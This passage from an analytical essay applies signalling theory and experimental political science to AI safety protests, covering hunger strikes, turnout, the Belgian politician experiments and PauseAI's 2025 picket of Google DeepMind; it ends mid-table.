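Few real people will fit a rule as neat as P < d < S, so a receiver has to think in probabilities. Say that one in ten sincere campaigners would go on a long hunger strike, but only one in a thousand posers would. The likelihood ratio for sincerity is then

(1/10) ÷ (1/1,000) = 100

A receiver who began with a 20 per cent belief that the campaigner was sincere would end at 96 per cent, and one who began at 1 per cent would end at about 50 per cent. The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of posers who would fast. If one in fifty would, perhaps because they value the attention so much, the ratio is 5 and the 20 per cent belief rises only to 56 per cent.

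The same figures imply that not fasting is only weak evidence of insincerity. Nine in ten sincere campaigners don't fast, and neither do 999 in 1,000 insincere ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90. PauseAI's members therefore seem only slightly less sincere when a Stop AI member fasts and they don't.

Biggs argues that sacrifice can show a leader is sincere. Supporters have reason to fear that a leader is exploiting the movement for power or money, but an opportunist takes part only if the private rewards outweigh the personal sacrifice. Someone who gives up more than she could privately gain is therefore not an opportunist. Gandhi began his first political fast, in 1918, the day after he heard that striking textile workers were complaining that he came and went by car and ate well while they suffered.

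Lang and colleagues (2023) found experimental support for part of this. In four studies with a total of 1,440 Americans, participants played a public goods game in which they decided how much to contribute to a pot that benefited their whole group, and groups competed with one another. Participants who chose to send a costly signal were more cooperative, and groups made up of them would have won most of the contests. The effect disappeared when the experimenters assigned people to signal, suggesting that the signal revealed commitment but did not create it. A movement that pressed its members into fasting would therefore weaken the fast as evidence of their commitment, although an online game with small stakes is quite different from a hunger strike.

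However, not every receiver wants to know whether protesters are sincere. An official who is already 95 per cent sure of their sincerity learns little from a ratio of 100. Biggs thinks that voluntary sacrifice works mainly on people who already identify with the movement. These people learn that the protesters are committed, and they may feel grateful and obliged to contribute. He mentions one effect on authorities, who realise that they cannot deter the protesters, but only "for completeness", and he doubts that it matters much in practice.

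Hostile observers can also accept that a hunger striker is sincere and still dismiss her. Biggs notes that people explain away even a death for a cause by calling the protester deranged or the dupe of an organisation. The forum commenter quoted above admitted having no good rule for telling legitimate protest from "delusional self-harm", and leaned towards the latter. Such an observer accepts the ratio of 100 but thinks the hunger striker has poor judgement.

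### What it shows about breadth

The number of people who fast is much weaker evidence of how many share their concern. Imagine an official who expects one hunger striker in a given year if concern about AI is narrow and two if it is wide. With the Poisson formula that the previous section used for turnout, the likelihood ratio for wide concern after seeing n hunger strikers is

(2 ÷ 1)ⁿ × e^−(2 − 1) = 2ⁿ × e^−1

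| Hunger strikers | Likelihood ratio for wide concern | A 20 per cent belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 8 per cent |
| 1 | 0.74 | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 1.5 | 27 per cent |
| 3 | 2.9 | 42 per cent |

One hunger striker slightly lowers the official's belief that concern is wide, because she would have expected two if it were. Three hunger strikers raise that belief, but by much less than a single fast raised her belief in sincerity. It would take six, with a ratio of about 24, to match the picket in the previous section's first calculation, where a turnout of 36 gave a ratio of 20.

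One hunger striker would be stronger evidence of wide concern if the official had expected fewer. If the official had expected 0.1 under narrow concern and 0.2 under wide concern, seeing one would favor wide concern by 1.8 to 1. But as long as wide concern only doubles the expected number, seeing one striker can never favor it by more than 2 to 1.

Three fasters may also represent fewer than three decisions. If they are friends who agreed to fast together, and the official would have expected one such group under narrow concern and two under wide concern, her ratio is back at 0.74. The expected number of fasters may not even rise with the breadth of concern. If fasters come from a small core of activists whose size doesn't depend on public opinion, the ratio is 1 however many people fast.

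A small number of hunger strikers does not show that few people support their cause. *Starving for change*, a study of hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004, found that they were typically small, so an official should not expect even a popular cause to produce hundreds of strikers.

### What it shows about accuracy

At most, a sacrifice shows that someone believes what she says. She could still be wrong, so we also need to know how reliable her belief is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3 per cent of the public would become seriously alarmed about AI if the danger were real, and 2 per cent would if it were not. Among engineers who have seen the relevant test results, the figures are 30 per cent and 5 per cent. A further 5 per cent of each group would claim to be alarmed when they were not, whether or not the danger were real.

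| Who professes alarm | Ratio for real danger, from her words alone | Ratio after a sacrifice that only a believer would make |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 8 ÷ 7 = 1.1 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| Engineer who has seen test results | 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5 | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 |

Sacrifice makes both people more credible, but the engineer's word alone is still better evidence than the other person's hunger strike. Anyone who wants to judge the warning accurately should therefore care more about who is fasting than about how long they fast. The engineer can also show that she means it through other sacrifices, such as resigning.

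Lai's account suggests a more direct link between sacrifice and accuracy. In his view, people accept punishment for a cause only if they think it reasonable enough to persuade others who look closely, because otherwise they would suffer in vain. This works if protesters judge their own arguments well, but many people are confident in bad ones. It also fits AI safety poorly, because when the possible harm is extinction, even a small chance of being right can justify a fast as well as a march. A hunger striker may also be one of Lohmann's extremists, and an official has as much reason to discount extremists who fast as those who march.

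Biggs describes a case in which protesters' suffering was evidence for their claim. White Northerners who heard arguments for and against segregated lunch counters in the American South had no easy way to judge how much segregation hurt black people. Black protesters provided credible evidence of that harm by accepting assault and months in jail for trying to buy lunch. Their suffering bore on the dispute because the dispute was about their own lives. AI safety protesters make a claim about how future machines will behave, and hunger strikes have no comparable connection to it.

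### Whose protest is costly?

The same reasoning applies to ordinary marches and pickets, which are harder for some people than for others. The political scientist LaGina Gause builds on this in a model of legislators who want to be re-elected but don't know which issues matter most to their constituents. A group with little money or free time finds it so hard to protest that it will do it only over something very important to it, while a group with plenty of both can protest over almost anything. A legislator should therefore take more notice when the poorer group protests.

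Suppose, as a made-up example, that an issue's importance to a group is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and that a group protests whenever the importance exceeds the burden of protesting. If that burden is 8 for a poor group and 2 for a rich one, the issues that bring out the poor group have an average importance of 9, compared with 6 for the rich group. When the groups stay at home, the average importance is 4 for the poor group and 1 for the rich one, so a legislator shouldn't assume that a poor group that stays at home is content.

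Gause (2020) tested the argument in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* by comparing votes in the US Congress between 1991 and 1996 with *New York Times* reports of protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of non-protesters. They were also more likely to support protesters from racial and ethnic minorities, low-income groups and grassroots groups than protesters with more resources. In her book on the same subject, *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, she found that a legislator's party, race and electoral vulnerability changed the size of this response but seldom its direction.

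The evidence comes from real votes, which is rare in research on protest, and the ordering matches the model's prediction. But nobody assigned the protests at random. Groups with few resources may save their efforts for legislators who already seem sympathetic. They may also need a larger or more dramatic protest to get into the *New York Times*, so Gause may partly have been comparing those protests with ordinary ones.

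AI safety activists may not benefit from the same effect. UnHerd's description of the field suggests that many of them are educated and well connected. A Saturday picket is a small burden for a software engineer with savings and flexible hours. If a legislator reasons as Gause suggests, thirty such protesters will impress her less than thirty night-shift cleaners would.

Fasting or going to prison may demand a more equal sacrifice from an engineer and a cleaner than donating money does. Lai argues that people value their health, life and freedom more or less equally whatever their wealth, whereas a donation that would ruin one person is trivial to another. On this view, an affluent movement has more to gain from a hunger strike than a poor one, because its ordinary protests reveal so little about commitment. But the equality is only rough. Someone with savings, a good doctor and an understanding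 employer can fast at less risk than someone without them, and an engineer on a work visa might lose more from an arrest than a citizen with no career to protect. The receiver of the signal therefore can't judge a protester's sacrifice by their income and has to consider what that person stands to lose.

Well-connected activists also have easier ways to be heard. If someone who could publish an article or arrange a meeting with a legislator goes on hunger strike instead, she may have tried those without success, or she may prefer drama, and observers can't tell which from the fast alone.

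Gause's mechanism also depends on elections, so it can't explain why an AI company's chief executive would respond. Even for elected politicians, a group has to be large enough to matter. Seth Hill's 2022 book *Frustrated Majorities* models candidates who know what voters want but not how strongly they want it, so they infer it from actions that take effort or money, such as emails, personal contacts and campaign contributions. In the model, candidates who only want to win sometimes side with an intense minority against an apathetic majority. Hill's *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie’s Review* emphasises that they will side with the majority if the minority is too small or not intense enough.

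In a constituency where 60,000 voters mildly oppose a pause in AI development and 2 per cent of them would change their vote over it, a candidate who supported a pause would lose 1,200 votes. If 5,000 people want a pause and 40 per cent of them would change their vote over it, she would gain 2,000 votes and should support it. If only 500 people want a pause, she should oppose it even if all 500 would fast for a month, because they could add at most 500 votes.

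Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023), in *Frustrated Majorities*, a review of Hill's book, question the assumption that candidates know what the majority wants but not how strongly people feel. They think the reverse could just as easily be true, because actions that involve sacrifice are so visible. If so, a candidate who sees a hunger strike outside an AI company learns more about intensity, which she already understood. The reviewers also separate how strongly people feel about an issue from how much weight they give it when they vote. Someone may have fierce views on AI and still choose a candidate because of the economy. This hardly applies to a person who has stopped eating over AI, but it may well apply to the sympathisers whose votes the candidate is trying to count. The reviewers also ask whether a sacrifice can be so great that it harms its own cause, a possibility that Hill's logic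 of intensity leaves open.

### Somebody will always do something extreme

A sceptic may say of any hunger strike that a large enough population always contains somebody willing to go on one. In *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* (2014), the statistician David Hand calls the general principle the law of truly large numbers, under which we should expect even a very improbable event if it has enough opportunities to happen. *Littlewood’s Law and the Global Media* applies this to news: among about eight billion people, something with a one-in-a-billion chance per person each month will happen about eight times a month, and modern media can bring every instance to everybody's attention.

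Suppose that only one person in 100 million would go on hunger strike over AI. In a country of 300 million people, the expected number of hunger strikers is 3, and the chance of at least one is 95 per cent. If wider concern doubled the rate, that chance would be 99.8 per cent. An official who hears only that somebody is on hunger strike over AI therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.05 for wide concern, which is almost no evidence. She learns a little more if she knows how many hunger strikers there are, as in the earlier table.

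The objection is much weaker against the claim that this woman is sincere. Being one in 100 million doesn't make her a fraud, and the ratio of 100 already allows for the few posers who would fast. Her rarity is a reason not to treat her as typical of anybody else.

Repetition weakens the objection if hunger strikes happen more often than the official would expect from a narrow movement. The official in the earlier example expects one hunger striker a year if concern is narrow and two if it is wide. If she sees two new hunger strikers a year, the ratio for wide concern reaches 3.2 after three years and 6.9 after five. If she sees only one a year, the ratio falls to 0.40 after three years, because that is the rate she expects from a narrow movement. A second fast by the same person is further evidence of that person's persistence, but not of how many others share the concern.

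On a hunger strike, as at a picket, newcomers to protest are better evidence of wide concern than regulars. If the official would expect 0.1 newcomers on hunger strike when concern is narrow and 0.5 when it is wide, seeing one newcomer gives a ratio of about 3.4, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary hunger striker in the table. A reporter who finds out whether a hunger striker has protested before therefore gives readers useful information.

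Relevant expertise addresses a different part of the objection, because it bears on whether the danger is real. But a sceptic can reply that a few experts would be alarmed even if the danger were negligible. If 10,000 people understand the technology well, and one in a thousand of them would be desperately worried whatever the evidence, there will be about ten such experts. If one of the 10,000 goes on hunger strike outside a laboratory, that is a reason to listen to her arguments and to find out how many of the other 9,999 agree with her.

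## Do politicians respond more to numbers or to commitment?

The models of Lohmann, Spence and Gause describe what a careful official should conclude from a crowd or a sacrifice. Real politicians are busy and already hold opinions, so they may use simpler rules. In 2015, Wouters and Walgrave ran a vignette experiment to test how Belgian politicians react to protests. In this kind of experiment, researchers show people randomly varied descriptions or films of an event and compare their responses.

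Their team took a laptop to the offices of 269 elected politicians, including 12 ministers and 6 party leaders. About 65 per cent of those they approached agreed to take part, a very high rate for politicians. Each watched two invented television news items, about a minute long, on a march in Brussels for a quicker and more humane asylum procedure. The researchers made 32 versions, independently varying the protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers, commitment and diversity. Diversity had no significant effect.

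After each clip, the politicians answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10. Wouters and Walgrave combined the answers into three scores. Salience covers whether the protesters interested the politician and whether she would mention them to colleagues. Position covers whether she sympathised and agreed with them. Intended action covers whether she would consider taking a public stance or a formal step, such as asking a question in parliament. The table shows how much each score changed when a feature went from low to high.

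| Feature | Salience | Position | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | 0.032 | 0.381* | 0.116 |
| Unity | 0.279* | 0.353* | 0.350* |
| Numbers | 0.345* | 0.282* | 0.439* |
| Commitment | 0.181 | 0.109 | 0.156 |

An asterisk marks an effect that is significant at 5 per cent, meaning that chance would produce an effect that large less than one time in twenty if the feature made no real difference. Numbers and unity had significant effects on all three scores, worthiness had one only on position, and commitment had none.

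Commitment came closest to a significant effect on salience. When Wouters and Walgrave analysed the two salience questions separately, they found that politicians were significantly more likely to mention a committed protest to colleagues (p = 0.014), but not significantly more interested in it (p = 0.397). With six questions, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck is up to 8 per cent, so this is only a hint that commitment makes politicians more likely to talk about a protest.

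All these effects are small compared with that of the politicians' existing views. In the researchers' model, a French-speaking politician from a left-wing party who specialised in asylum and fully favoured asylum-seekers would score 9.54 on intended action, while one with the opposite traits would score 2.21. That gap is almost 17 times the effect of numbers. The order of the clips also affected politicians' positions more than any single feature did. They agreed with the protesters 0.61 points less after the second clip, perhaps because the novelty had worn off.

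Belgian politicians already had firm opinions about asylum, so Wouters and Walgrave expect protests on newer issues to have more room to change minds. AI safety could be such an issue. They also tested whether some kinds of politician respond more to particular features of a protest, and none of the 48 combinations was significant. But such tests are weak. Even if a large crowd had influenced half of the politicians three times as much as the other half, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

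### How secure is the ranking?

Numbers had a significant effect and commitment did not, but this doesn't establish that numbers had a larger effect. On intended action, the two estimates differ by 0.283. Each has a standard error of 0.111, which measures how far it would typically stray from the truth by chance. Treating the estimates as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.111² + 0.111²), or 0.157, so

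z = 0.283 ÷ 0.157 ≈ 1.8

The difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level, which requires a z of at least 1.96. If numbers and commitment had equal effects, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 7 per cent of the time. The differences for salience and position are not significant either, with z at about 1.2. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of commitment on intended action runs from −0.06 to 0.37, so commitment may have had no effect, or an effect nearly as large as the one estimated for numbers. The best guess is still that these politicians responded more to numbers.

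### What "small" and "committed" meant

In the clips with low numbers, the voiceover gave a turnout of about 500, much less than expected, and the pictures showed gaps in the crowd. In the clips with high numbers, more than 5,000 people had come, much more than expected, and the camera panned across a packed street. Size and expectation always changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If Lohmann is right that politicians compare turnout with what they expected, falling short of expectations could account for much of the effect, and a crowd of 500 that beat expectations might have done well. Even the small protest in the experiment was far larger than most AI safety pickets.

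In the committed version, the protesters had already demonstrated in Antwerp ten days earlier and planned to march again the following week. One chanted through a megaphone and another shook a clenched fist. In the uncommitted version, no further protest was planned, and a participant stood around drinking and smoking. Neither version showed visible sacrifice, such as going hungry, losing a job or choosing to go to prison, so the experiment tested only a mild form of persistence.

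Announcing another march was also a weak signal of persistence, because organisers can easily do it even if they expect nobody to come. Belgian politicians may have expected more protests anyway. One of the researchers had counted at least 446 protests about asylum and migration in Brussels between 2001 and 2010, nearly one a week. A hunger strike over AI is much rarer, and might have a larger effect for that reason alone.

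Arrests are harder to classify. They appeared in the clips with low worthiness, after demonstrators had broken shop windows and fought with police, and those clips lowered politicians' agreement with the protesters by 0.38 points. Protesters who sit in front of an AI company's entrance until police take them away hope the arrest will show commitment, but a politician who sees only a short news report may take it as a sign of disorder. The experiment doesn't show how politicians would react to a peaceful arrest.

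The results for unity may be more useful to a small group. In the clips with low unity, some marchers wanted a better asylum policy and others wanted peace in Syria. No Belgian politician would have objected to peace in Syria, so Wouters and Walgrave attribute the lower scores to the muddled message. Thirty people can agree on one demand more easily than three thousand can, and they can do it without going on hunger strike.

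Groups often give up some unity to get a bigger crowd. In February 2026, PauseAI's British branch marched through King's Cross in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms that AI already causes. About 300 people came, roughly half from each group, so the alliance probably doubled the turnout. In the Belgian experiment, a tenfold increase in numbers raised intended action by 0.439. If every doubling has the same effect, one doubling would raise it by about 0.13, much less than the 0.350 by which a divided message lowered it. The comparison is rough because the two groups' aims overlap more than asylum policy and peace in Syria do, and 300 people may have crossed a threshold that 150 would not.

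### Did commitment matter more when few people came?

If the effects are additive, commitment would recover about 36 per cent of the intended action that a protest loses by being small (0.156 ÷ 0.439), compared with 39 per cent for position and 52 per cent for salience. Unity would recover about 80 per cent of the lost intended action, although the gap between unity and commitment is no more certain than the gap between numbers and commitment.

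Commitment might matter more at a small protest than at a large one, which would be good news for a group that can't draw a crowd. If numbers and commitment multiply, as in Tilly's formula, commitment matters more at a large protest. A study could distinguish these possibilities by measuring the effect of commitment at a large protest and subtracting its effect at a small one. This difference, the interaction between numbers and commitment, would be negative if commitment mattered more at small protests, positive if the two multiplied and zero if they added. Wouters and Walgrave tested 48 interactions, each between a feature of the protest and a characteristic of the politician, but their article reports no test of the interaction between numbers and commitment.

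Their design would also have made such a test very imprecise. Each politician saw either a large, committed protest and a small, uncommitted one, or a large, uncommitted protest and a small, committed one. This efficiently measures the effect of numbers or commitment alone, because it compares each politician with herself. But nobody saw commitment change while numbers stayed the same, so measuring the interaction means comparing different politicians, whose opinions varied enormously.

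The variation that Wouters and Walgrave report implies a standard error of about 0.6 for this interaction on intended action, more than five times the standard error for numbers. The interaction would have to be about 1.2 points to reach significance, but raising worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment together from low to high increased intended action by only about 1.1 points. So even a substantial tendency for commitment to make up for small numbers would probably have gone undetected.

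Every politician in the experiment saw a protest of some kind, so the results can't show whether a disappointing march of 500 helped or harmed a cause compared with no march. For a group that can bring only thirty people, the comparison with no march matters more than the comparison with a march of 5,000.

### Ten protesters or five hundred

A later Belgian experiment used a protest closer in size to an AI safety picket. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, the political scientist Elena Leuschner (2024) surveyed 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels. Each read a short description of a protest in their own municipality about the shortage of affordable housing. Depending on the version, 10 or 500 people attended, and they either all chanted peacefully or some of them squatted in an abandoned house and disturbed the neighbours. The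 protesters demanded that the politician either convert a vacant office into affordable homes or "resolve the housing crisis".

The politicians then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they were to react in each of six ways. The table shows how their answers changed. Asterisks again mark significance at 5 per cent.

| Reaction | 500 protesters instead of 10 | Peaceful instead of partly squatting |
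|---|---|---|
| Listen to the demands | 0.06 | 0.38* |
| Offer a personal meeting | 0.04 | 0.20* |
| Get party colleagues to pay attention | 0.20* | 0.23* |
| Not react | −0.18* | 0.05 |
| Want police to secure the site | 0.44* | −0.96* |
| Want disruptive protesters arrested | 0.27* | −0.68* |

Having fifty times as many protesters made almost no difference to whether a politician would listen to or meet them. A large crowd made her more likely to raise housing with her party and less likely to do nothing, but it also made her want more police. Leuschner suggests that politicians may have found it impractical to talk to such a large group. The results partly agree with those of Wouters and Walgrave, who also found that a large crowd made an issue more salient, but they don't suggest that a tiny protest is futile. The estimates imply that a politician facing ten peaceful protesters with a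 general demand would rate her chance of offering a meeting at about 5.3 out of 7, where 5 means "fairly likely".

It is easy to say you would meet ten residents, and some politicians may have given that answer because it looked best. Local politicians also live among the people who protest at them. A minister who gets hundreds of requests a week may be less willing to meet protesters.

Leuschner counted 500 people as a large protest, while Wouters and Walgrave used the same figure for their small one. Leuschner checked that figure against records of real housing protests, and 500 would be extraordinary in most Flemish towns. It was a poor turnout for the Brussels march in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment only because the voiceover described it that way. The two experiments therefore can't be combined into a single scale on which each extra protester counts for a fixed amount.

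Leuschner did not vary commitment, but squatting is similar in that squatters accept discomfort and legal risk. On average, squatting made politicians less willing to listen. Left-wing politicians were about as willing to listen to squatters as to peaceful protesters, and Leuschner thinks this may be because they assumed the squatters were their own voters. The squatters also annoyed the neighbours, so the result is more relevant to blocking an office entrance than to a hunger strike, in which protesters impose the suffering on themselves.

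A precise demand did not help either. Politicians were slightly less inclined to listen to protesters who wanted a vacant office converted than to those who wanted the housing crisis resolved, though the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Perhaps politicians felt they already understood the more precise request.

### Are politicians counting votes?

The usual explanation for the effect of numbers is that politicians treat a crowd as a sample of voters. Leuschner asked the politicians in her study to guess what share of the protesters had voted for their party. The average guess was 29 per cent. It was about 8 percentage points higher for peaceful protests than for disruptive ones, but only about 2 points higher for large protests than for small ones, a difference that was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Even at the same share, 500 protesters include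 more of a politician's voters than 10 do, so politicians who were mainly counting votes should have been much more willing to meet the larger group, but they were not. Leuschner asked the question after the politicians had chosen their reactions, so some may have decided to listen first and then persuaded themselves that the protesters were their voters.

The asylum march also fits this explanation poorly. Wouters and Walgrave acknowledge that its participants, who came across mainly as poor and foreign, posed little credible electoral threat, yet politicians responded to their numbers. Politicians may have imagined sympathetic voters behind the marchers, or they may simply treat any large crowd as important. In the second case, a small group can't make up for its size by explaining how many people quietly agree with it. It would have to look big or give politicians some other reason to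 pay attention.

### Protesting again and again

Outside experiments, researchers have often measured commitment by how frequently a movement protests. Wouters and Walgrave summarise mixed findings from this research. Marco Giugni, who studied American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995, is among those who found little or no effect on policy. Others did find an effect, including Brayden King and two colleagues, who studied congressional attention to rights issues from 1960 to 1986, and Walgrave and Rens Vliegenthart, in an earlier study of Belgium.

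Frequency is a poor measure of commitment. Twelve monthly protests of thirty people could reflect persistence by the same thirty or broader support from 360 people who each came once. Politicians' attention may also lead to frequent protests, as it can to high turnout. Evidence about frequency doesn't directly apply to a fast or a prison sentence, which can show great commitment in a single event.

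### The picket at Google DeepMind

In experiments, researchers choose which protest politicians see or read about. A 2025 campaign in London shows how a small protest group reached politicians outside an experiment. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to be open about its AI safety tests and about whether governments took part in them. On 25 March 2025, it released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on its safety tests. PauseAI responded by picketing the London office of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, on 30 June.

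The protesters staged a mock trial on Google's doorstep. Their immediate demands were much narrower than a pause. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, give a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside organisations that test each model (PauseAI, 2025).

On its website, PauseAI (2025) had promised more than 100 people, but about 60 came, a shortfall of at least 40 per cent. The Islington Tribune's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* had also predicted large numbers. Yet it was PauseAI's biggest protest so far, and its British branch had never before drawn as many as 50. In *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Loubser recalled that only two people took part in the group's 2023 protest in the same neighbourhood, which the local paper had also covered. The turnout could therefore be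 seen as a disappointment or as evidence of rapid growth.

On 29 August, 60 days after the picket, PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. It repeated the picket's three demands word for word and accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". The published list has 63 signatories: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords (including two bishops), and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

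The politicians' public statements don't show that the 60 protesters won them over. Six of the 63 signatories supplied statements for the letter's web page, and all six wrote about Google's conduct or the need for openness. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if companies treated their commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, argued that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, told TIME to imagine a carmaker that released a vehicle and asked the public for feedback when the brakes failed. None of them mentioned the picket, its size or the protesters' commitment, and neither does the letter.

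The six signatories' silence about the picket is only weak evidence that it had no influence, because politicians seldom credit a protest for their opinions. If the picket had persuaded all six, and each had a one in ten chance of mentioning it, there would still be a 53 per cent chance that none of them would.

There is better evidence that the campaign reached politicians by email. According to PauseAI UK, volunteers emailed their own members of Parliament and asked them to sign. An MP who gets such an email learns that at least one voter in her constituency cares, which she can't learn from 60 strangers in King's Cross. Some of the emailers may have been at the protest, and it may have kept them active, so it could have helped without sending any signal to Parliament. Concern about votes can't explain all the signatures, because more than a third came from members of the House of Lords,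 who don't face elections.

Several signatories were probably sympathetic already. Browne, Kidron and the MP Ben Lake also appear among the supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, though it doesn't show whether they backed it before or after signing the letter. Still, the Belgian results suggest that an appeal like this would succeed mainly with receptive politicians. Specialists in asylum scored 2.3 points higher on intended action than their colleagues, about five times the effect of a large crowd. The narrow demands must have made signing easier too, since a politician could ask Google to keep its promise without supporting a pause in AI development.

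Google reacted differently to the two events. After the picket, it told Loubser that it would "continue to evolve" its testing and reporting, but gave no details about Gemini 2.5 Pro. When TIME asked about the letter, it named three outside testers. It also disclosed that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, only after its public release. Google had previously failed to answer a journalist's question about government testing. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Google still maintained it was fulfilling its commitments. The company later gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, although it may have planned to do so anyway.

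The letter had several advantages over the picket besides its signatories' status, including an exclusive story in an international magazine and a journalist with a specific question. So Google's different responses to the two don't show how much the politicians' signatures mattered. But they make the picket an unlikely cause of the disclosure, unless it helped to produce the letter.

According to Westminster Brief, the MP who opened a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare, and urged all MPs to read the group's briefing. Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, had been one of the two protesters in King's Cross more than two years earlier, in 2023, but the MP thanked him for his help with the debate rather than for his long commitment.

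## Does a small turnout put off the public and possible recruits?

PauseAI's London protests grew from two people in 2023 to about 60 in 2025, so a tiny protest evidently doesn't put everybody off. But nobody counted the passers-by who were put off by seeing only two protesters. Passers-by can also approve of protesters without wanting to join them.

A group should consider approval and willingness to join separately, because a display that wins over the public may do little for recruitment. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people see a news item about a picket, 40 per cent of them approve, and 1 per cent of those who approve would be willing to come next time. That makes 40 possible recruits. If a better display raises approval to 44 per cent, the group gains 4 more. If it instead doubles willingness to 2 per cent, the group gains another 40.

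### What wins a viewer's approval

Ruud Wouters, who had worked with Walgrave on the experiments with politicians, also tested how ordinary citizens react. *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019) reports his two experiments, which used altered television news items. Belgians watched an item about a demonstration by asylum seekers, and Americans watched one about a Black Lives Matter protest against police brutality. Wouters varied how diverse, worthy, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared, and measured how much viewers supported them. *Getting Public Opinion on their Side?*, an earlier summary of the same experiments, describes the Belgian sample as representative.

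In both countries, viewers gave more support to protesters who were diverse, behaved well and acted in unison. Neither numbers nor commitment was found to raise support in both countries. One of them may have mattered in one country, or had an effect too small to detect, so this doesn't prove that viewers ignore a small turnout. Still, it is discouraging for protesters who hope their commitment will make up for small numbers. It is mildly reassuring for a group of thirty, which can be diverse, well behaved and united without recruiting anyone else.

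Citizens seem to differ from the Belgian politicians, who responded significantly to numbers but not to diversity. Wouters explains the citizens' response by identification, a viewer's sense that the protesters are people like her. A viewer who notices someone of her own age or background in the crowd may find it easier to take the protesters' side. In the American experiment, identification accounted for only part of the effect of the protest's features.

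A small crowd can still give many viewers somebody to identify with. If an occupation makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random group of thirty people has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one person from it (1 − 0.95³⁰). But protesters aren't a random sample. If all thirty are young software engineers, most viewers will see nobody like themselves, and adding one retired nurse would probably win the group more approval than adding five more engineers.

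More varied members may also bring more varied opinions, which makes unity harder. Levine, in *the value of diversity and discussion within social movements*, argues that a movement needs both diversity and unity, and that combining them requires discussion.

Visible sacrifice may make protesters harder to identify with, which is a drawback if identification matters as much as Wouters thinks. Most viewers can imagine themselves on a march, but few can imagine refusing food for weeks, so a hunger striker might convince them of her sincerity and still seem quite unlike them. This is a conjecture, because the clips Wouters used showed demonstrations, not hunger strikes.

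Viewers' existing opinions strongly affected their reactions in both countries, as they did among politicians, but worthiness still seems to have mattered a good deal. Resilience's *What determines the success of movements today?* (2023), an article by Cathy Rogers of the non-profit Social Change Lab, describes "big differences" in Belgians' support between the more and less worthy protesters.

An experiment also ensures that every participant hears about the protest. Wouters (2025) points out in a research proposal, *Protest, Public opinion and Electoral preferences*, that citizens rarely experience a protest directly and mostly learn of it through the media. A picket of thirty may never reach them. Numbers could therefore matter a great deal to public support even if the people who see a protest hardly care how big it is.

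In *What makes a protest movement successful*, another Social Change Lab report, Ozden and Glover found a large body of evidence that high numbers help movements succeed, but very little evidence that committed protesters who attend regularly help. This may be partly because few researchers have studied the effect of commitment.

### From approving to joining

*How Tilly's WUNC Works* asked what makes bystanders willing to take part in a movement. It introduced WUNC-12, a measure of how worthy, united, numerous and committed people perceive a movement to be, and tested it in three online experiments. The results broadly supported the idea that a movement's signals change these perceptions, which in turn change people's willingness to join. Bystanders who rated a movement higher on this measure also tended to think it more legitimate and more effective.

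Movements that focused on a single issue and had a demographically varied membership scored higher on WUNC-12, and people were more willing to join them. A group of thirty can have both qualities. This evidence suggests that a small group would do better to recruit different kinds of people who want the same thing than to ally with a group that has other demands.

For such a group, it would be useful to know whether looking committed attracts recruits even when the group looks small. An overall link between the four perceptions and willingness to join can't settle that, because somebody who likes a movement may rate it highly on everything. Suppose willingness to join has a correlation of 0.5 with perceived numbers and 0.3 with perceived commitment, and the two perceptions have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. With perceived numbers held constant, the standardised effect of perceived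 commitment is

(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = 0

With these invented figures, commitment appears to attract recruits only because people who think a movement is committed also tend to think it is large. If the correlation between commitment and willingness were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the result would be 0.31, and a small group could reasonably hope to recruit by looking committed. Even then, people might be seeing commitment in movements they already wanted to join. A convincing test would show bystanders a protest of thirty people and vary only how committed the protesters looked.

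### Does a bigger crowd attract people?

Rogers suggests that as a protest grows, people think it more likely to succeed, so more of them want to join. But people who expect a huge crowd may also free ride, deciding that the protest doesn't need them. Two studies in Germany tested which effect is stronger by changing what people expected and then asking whether they would attend or had attended.

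*Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) studied two confrontations between the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and left-leaning counter-protesters, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. The researchers used Facebook ads to find likely participants on both sides. Each respondent saw a turnout forecast for both protests, chosen at random from a low and a high estimate from people such as police, journalists and academics. The estimates were 5,000 and 10,000 in Berlin, and 1,000 and 3,000 in Erfurt. Respondents then rated how likely they were to attend.

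| Effect of a high forecast instead of a low one | AfD supporters (567) | Counter-protest supporters (897) |
|---|---|---|
| Own side's turnout: willingness to attend, in standard deviations | −0.15* | 0.17* |
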